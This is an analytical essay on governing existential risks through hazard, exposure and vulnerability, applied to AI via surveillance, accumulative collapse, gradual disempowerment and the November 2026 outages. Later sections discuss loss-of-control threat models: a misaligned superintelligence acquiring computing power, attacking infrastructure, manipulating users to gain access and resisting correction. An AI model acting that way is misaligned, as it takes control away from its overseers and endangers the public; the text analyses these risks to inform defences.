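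The three-layer model supports doing both but gives no general reason to prefer adaptation. Halving any one of the three chances halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend finding the chance that the available money can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, they would spend on deflection and on securing food, and little on the response layer between them. For most risks, the first measures at each layer are the cheapest, so a large budget should cover all three layers, though a small one may do more good if spent on a single layer.

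The case for law is that most of the weaknesses and exposures in the paper's tables come from how people organise their societies, though the hazard itself may be technological or natural. Liu and colleagues conclude that legal scholars should work on an equal footing with technical experts and philosophers, and that rights, responsibility and other central legal institutions could reduce vulnerability and exposure. They don't propose a specific rule or treaty.

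Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest more specific measures: insurance that makes companies bear the expected cost of accidents, a stronger political voice for future generations, and more blame for anyone who creates or hides a catastrophic risk. They also point out that blame can make dangers worse by giving people a reason to conceal them. A law that assigns such blame would probably need inspectors, or protection for employees who report a problem.

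Sundaram and Mani report that governments mostly deal with global catastrophic risks one hazard at a time, and that the responsible international institutions often lack clear means of enforcement. The underlying drivers and vulnerabilities receive even patchier attention. Liu and colleagues want lawyers to fill this gap. But if states can't agree on enforceable rules for a well-defined danger such as biological weapons, they will find it harder to agree on rules for a danger as diffuse as dependence on shared infrastructure.

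Liu and colleagues include better worldwide vaccine production and subsidies for technical AI safety research among the technical fixes that may bring only "symbolic" safety. They add that overcoming pandemics or nuclear war would achieve little if humanity succumbed to social strife or ecosystem collapse some decades later.

"Hollow" goes too far, because those decades would be worth having and would give people time to work on the remaining dangers. Vaccine production would help against almost any pandemic, whatever started it, so it is less narrow than it sounds. The warning about complacency is sensible, but the paper gives no example of a government that relaxed its other efforts after a technical success.

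### Cures that harm, and the problem of priorities

Liu and colleagues worry that their own proposals could cause iatrogenesis, the medical term for harm caused by the healer. Their table of vulnerabilities includes an example. Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but if a war or another disaster interrupted the spraying, the suppressed warming would return very quickly. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that international coordination can make countries more dependent on one another, which increases systemic risk if they manage it badly.

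Another worry is that the paper counts ingrained failings of governance, such as missing global institutions and perverse bureaucratic incentives, among the vulnerabilities, so fixing them partly depends on weak institutions repairing themselves. But some institutions are stronger than others, and a grid regulator can require studies of transformers before global institutions improve. The worry is still a reason to prefer narrow tasks for bodies that already function to ambitious new designs.

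Liu and colleagues also admit that adding vulnerability and exposure makes it harder to frame a response, and they leave open whether the gain is worth the added complexity. They hope to raise "otherwise mundane considerations within politics, economics and society" to the level of existential risk, with examples including greeting rituals, globalised diets and urbanisation. Critics can object that if all of these are existential, governments can no longer use the word to decide what to do first. Liu and colleagues reply in part that better governance would benefit people anyway. That is a good reason to adopt cheap reforms, but it applies equally to reforms that have nothing to do with human survival.

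In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) tried to set priorities among 302 hazards that UNDRR had earlier listed with the International Science Council. They asked experts which of these could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses to select ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and infrastructure disruption. They treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that can create or worsen many other hazards. They concluded that resources should go to the most critical threats, and that researchers should look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could halt a disaster while it is still growing.

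The selection is rough because Stauffer and colleagues chose the hazards on which respondents agreed most, and agreement that a hazard could escalate is weak evidence of how likely or severe the result would be. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while those who considered flash floods split 38 to 39. Harmful algal blooms were included, although the briefing mostly describes damage to fisheries, food supplies and health, far short of the death of a tenth of humanity.

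Still, the exercise shows that one can take systemic dangers seriously without treating them all alike. Vulnerabilities would need their own ranking, and the three layers suggest a starting point. A weakness deserves priority if it undermines several layers, does so for many hazards, and is cheap to repair. These criteria can conflict. Distrust between governments weakens every layer but is very hard to fix, while emergency food production mainly strengthens resilience, but a government could simply pay for it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether additional money should go to particular risks, groups of similar risks, or their underlying factors.

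### Influence and resemblance

Like "Governing Boring Apocalypses", the UN briefing by Stauffer and colleagues analyses disasters in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. This similarity isn't evidence of influence, since the briefing takes its definitions from UNDRR's own terminology and doesn't cite the 2018 paper. It does cite the later article *Apocalypse Now?*, in passages on pandemics and the need for international cooperation. There may also be an indirect link through a review that Sundaram and Mani, two of the briefing's co-authors, prepared to inform it. The published review discusses the 2018 paper, but it dates from two years after the briefing.

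The paper's influence on researchers is better documented. In their review, Sundaram and Mani call its framing "influential" and name two works that it shaped. One is the volcano study, which borrowed the term "existential vulnerabilities" and appears with a reprint of the 2018 paper in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Mani co-wrote both the study and the review, so she knows what influenced her own work but is not an independent judge of the wider field. She and Sundaram also thank Maas for his support. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the 2018 paper too and say that their scheme contributes to its goal of looking "beyond hazards", but they developed a different classification.

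Sundaram and Mani summarise the paper's formula as hazard times vulnerability. They leave out exposure and the four categories of origin, which suggests that the idea of an existential vulnerability has been adopted more widely than the taxonomy built around it.

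## Applying the analysis to AI

When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, research on existential risk from AI was mostly about superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human. Researchers asked whether such a system might arise quickly by improving itself, when that could happen, and how to align its goals with human interests. Liu and colleagues called this work worthwhile and necessary, but said it dealt only with AI's most direct path to catastrophe. They accepted that a superintelligence could be enough to cause an existential outcome, but argued that weaker systems could also lead to one in combination with other technologies or political trends.

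### One surveillance system, several effects

The paper's most developed example is surveillance. A government could use AI to hack devices automatically, track the location of people and equipment, analyse the data and send out autonomous drones. It might then catch someone engineering a pandemic before the pathogen got out, which would reduce a hazard.

A totalitarian government could also use the same system to identify people to arrest. That would be terrible, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime lasted. Surveillance could help it last by preventing the usual threats to such regimes, such as plots within the army or mass protest. Liu and colleagues don't explain this step. Their example would also require the regime to cover the world, or at least to have no rival that could outlast it.

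The third effect is on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. States therefore hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI could find them, a government might fear losing its weapons and launch sooner in a crisis. A false alarm like the one in 1967 would then be more dangerous, because commanders would have less time to discover the mistake.

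In all three cases the system does what its operators want, so it would pass a safety test that checked only whether it followed their instructions. Whether it makes the world safer on balance depends on who runs it and on what rival states believe it can detect.

Liu and colleagues also describe a less direct danger. Automation may put people out of work, and automated cyberattacks and propaganda may spread distrust. Though not catastrophic in themselves, these effects could push governments into rushed regulation at home and make them less willing to cooperate abroad. Governments would then be worse at dealing with AI, synthetic biology and climate change. Such a weakness can undermine several layers of defence at once, although the paper offers no evidence of how large the effect would be.

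### From risk factors to accumulated risk

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites the 2018 paper and continues its argument. It takes the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be an existential risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to use or develop weapons of mass destruction.

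Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could be a risk factor without reaching human-level general intelligence, mainly by changing who holds power and by making information less secure. For example, if American officials fear that China is about to overtake them in an AI arms race, they may cut safety precautions, invest in autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers. The fear can have these effects even if it is mistaken. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly leave aside AI's benefits, so they identify ways AI could increase the total risk but don't show that its net effect is to increase it.

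*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) developed this line of thought into the accumulative hypothesis that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis that an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

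The mechanism starts with a local disturbance, such as a software bug in one model. Other systems depend on that model's output, so they pass the error on and may enlarge it. Disruptions in the economy, politics and the military can also worsen one another. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct itself, until society reaches a threshold at which even a modest shock causes an abrupt change.

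Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and poorly secured household devices give attackers a way into critical infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

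The scenario shows how earlier damage could make a blackout much harder to manage. But a simultaneous attack on three continents is a large shock, so the scenario is weak evidence that a minor trigger would be enough. The last step, from global collapse to irrecoverable collapse, also needs more support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity going extinct, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. That explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why nobody would rebuild. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an argument that the probability of an irrecoverable collapse is extremely low, though they still use Kasirzadeh's distinction to organise the systemic risks in their textbook chapter.

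Kasirzadeh does not cite Liu and colleagues, but she cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen and thanks Maas for his comments, so the earlier paper may have influenced her work indirectly.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to existential catastrophe that needs no collapse. It also doesn't cite the 2018 paper, though it does cite an early version of Kasirzadeh's article and Bostrom's concept of a "whimper". Its central idea differs from both.

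Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who neglect the population too badly lose the labour and cooperation their power depends on.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and states depend less on people. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and automated police and armies make protest less of a threat to it. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

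Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to restrain another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state redistributes income from AI, for instance, it gains leverage over citizens who live on its payments and have lost their economic leverage over it. People may stay rich but lose control over the direction of society or, in a worse outcome, become unable to afford land, energy or food.

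This scenario fits the word "boring" better than Kasirzadeh's blackout does, but it fits the formula less well. Liu and colleagues say that even a very weak system needs an outside hazard to set off a catastrophe. Here the damage comes from ordinary decisions to adopt a useful technology, and it is hard to identify a separate shock. The argument that the damage would be permanent is also more direct, because people who lose their influence also lose the means to regain it.

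A formula from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, makes the difference clear. In simplified notation:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is an existential outcome, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome if C happens. Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs in the first term, which covers existential outcomes that follow C, so better recovery plans would reduce the risk by raising Q. Gradual disempowerment can belong in the second term, which covers existential outcomes without C. Even perfect disaster recovery would leave that term unchanged.

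Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or rights usually organise, and their resistance could slow, reverse or redirect AI's spread. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

The criticism fairly applies to Kasirzadeh's scenario, which includes riots but little organised politics before the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to fail. Resistance is also not always a safeguard. Jedlička warns that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke major social conflict, which is similar to the earlier worry about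 anxious publics and rushed regulation.

### If the hazard is overwhelming

This analysis may seem irrelevant to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Liu and colleagues concede that vulnerability matters little for a few overwhelming hazards, and a misaligned superintelligence may be one of them. It may also be harder to withstand than a natural hazard. A solar storm doesn't adapt to defenses, so strengthening transformers against one is real progress. A system pursuing a goal against human resistance could instead target the water supply or the people who run the grid. Defenders would have to protect every possible target, because the system would need to find only one gap.

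Kasirzadeh describes the decisive path in similar terms. The system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more. This process has no natural limit, and each gain makes it harder for people to intervene.

One could also argue that alignment should come first and the study of ordinary weaknesses can wait. An aligned superintelligence could help repair power grids and institutions, but those repairs would not help with alignment. Institutional reform also often takes decades, and a superintelligence might arrive sooner.

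This is a powerful argument if the system is that capable, has harmful goals and can act on them. The third condition is where exposure comes in. A supervolcano exists whatever people do, but people decide whether to connect an AI system to a bank, a laboratory or a weapon. (They also decide whether to build it, though that is better described as a decision about the hazard.)

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at Apollo Research. They recommend looking at where an AI system is deployed, what resources it could use and what it has permission to do. An operator should give it only the permissions its task requires, and should check beforehand whether a failure could spread to other systems. Operators can take these steps without knowing the AI's goals, which researchers still find hard to establish.

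"Governing Boring Apocalypses" argues that economic and military competition is likely to push operators to give AI systems broader access and more critical uses. It says that unless someone manages this carefully, society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability". In that state, advanced AI systems are capable enough to cause a loss of control if something triggers it, and they either have the access they need or could get it themselves. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger entirely, and society would have to keep preventing the trigger from taking effect for as long as the state lasted.

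In the terms used by Liu and colleagues, much of this "vulnerability" is exposure, because it concerns what the system can reach. The reply therefore works only while people decide what the system can reach. If a system can obtain access for itself, perhaps by manipulating its users, the objection applies again. Restrictions on access are thus most useful early, while people can still enforce them.

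The point Stix and colleagues make about malfunctions is a good reason to work on access alongside alignment, but it doesn't show that the two deserve equal effort. They give no probabilities, and what they count as losing control ranges from expensive but containable disasters to human extinction. An aligned system that malfunctioned might also be easier to stop, since it would have no goal of resisting correction.

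Sienicki and Sienicki take neither side in the dispute. They accept that some ways of losing control require capabilities far beyond those of present systems, while others depend more on how widely organisations deploy a system, what it can operate and how much institutions rely on it. But they add that this doesn't show that a moderately capable system could produce an existential outcome. Anyone who claims that it could must identify a permanent outcome and explain why safeguards and recovery would fail. They also hold that superhuman intelligence alone doesn't establish existential danger. Anyone who argues from superintelligence must still explain how the system would turn its abilities into effective action.

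### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had outages within days of one another. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers.

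AI still played an indirect part. AI tools are finding many new software flaws, and organisations are rushing to patch them before hackers can use them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that this rush can cause failures. This is a mild case of the harm that Liu and colleagues feared from their own remedies, in which a repair meant to reduce a vulnerability causes a new failure.

The outages also fit the ordinary-weakness view in another way. Small technical faults grounded aircraft for hours and disrupted email and office software around the world because so many people depended on the same systems. But the disruption was temporary, and although the failures happened in the same week, officials found no sign that one had caused another, as would happen in a cascade.

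For such outages to cause humanity a permanent loss, they would have to spread across many essential systems, and something would have to prevent people from ever restoring them. The outages are also little help in judging the argument about superintelligence, because officials found no sign of an attacker, let alone a highly capable one. But they suggest how the hazard and the vulnerability could aggravate each other. If AI tools get better at finding flaws, organisations will feel more pressure to install patches quickly, including ones they haven't tested properly.

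### Choosing measures

Distinguishing hazard, exposure and vulnerability is most useful here for checking which part of a danger a proposed measure would reduce. A government that fears an AI-driven attack on its power grid, for example, could ask whether each proposed measure would reduce the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability.

| What the measure reduces | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
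| Hazard | Aligning models; preventing them from helping attackers | Some developers may not do it |
| Exposure | Keeping grid controls off public networks; giving AI systems few permissions | Operators give up speed and convenience |
| Vulnerability | Fixing software flaws; keeping spare equipment; training staff to run the grid by hand | Costs money every year, and hurried fixes can cause outages |

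People who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on much of the middle row. Limited permissions reduce the damage from an AI system's mistakes or from a criminal using the system, and they may delay a much more capable system. Spare electrical transformers would help after an attack or a solar storm, but they would do little against a superintelligence that had many other ways to cause harm.

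*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) proposes a cycle for choosing and revising such measures. Society identifies a risk from AI, looks for possible responses, implements the best ones, and measures whether they work. The paper defines a resilient society as one with a strong capacity to keep doing this. In the patching rush, the risk is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them safely. One response is to install each patch on a few machines first. The last step should count the outages patches cause as well as the flaws they close, since a government that counted only the flaws could mistake a more fragile system for a safer one.

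Bernardi and colleagues point out that the cycle is harder to run for AI than for many other dangers because the technology changes quickly, its effects could be very large and its path to harm may be indirect. Indirect harm makes the first step especially difficult. A security agency can test whether a model breaks into a network, but it has no comparable test for whether AI is making governments less willing to cooperate.

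Newer work tries to measure resilience. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome of interest, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and the capacities thought to influence it, then designing a way to measure them. It cites a definition of resilience as the ability of groups or communities to cope with outside stresses and disturbances. This definition suits a blackout or a cyberattack, but a society could cope well with both while its citizens slowly lost their influence.

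To address that danger, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and AI's share of the economy as distinct from the shares of labour and capital. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues to pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around them grows as AI becomes more valuable. A country that adopted them on its own might also fall behind others.
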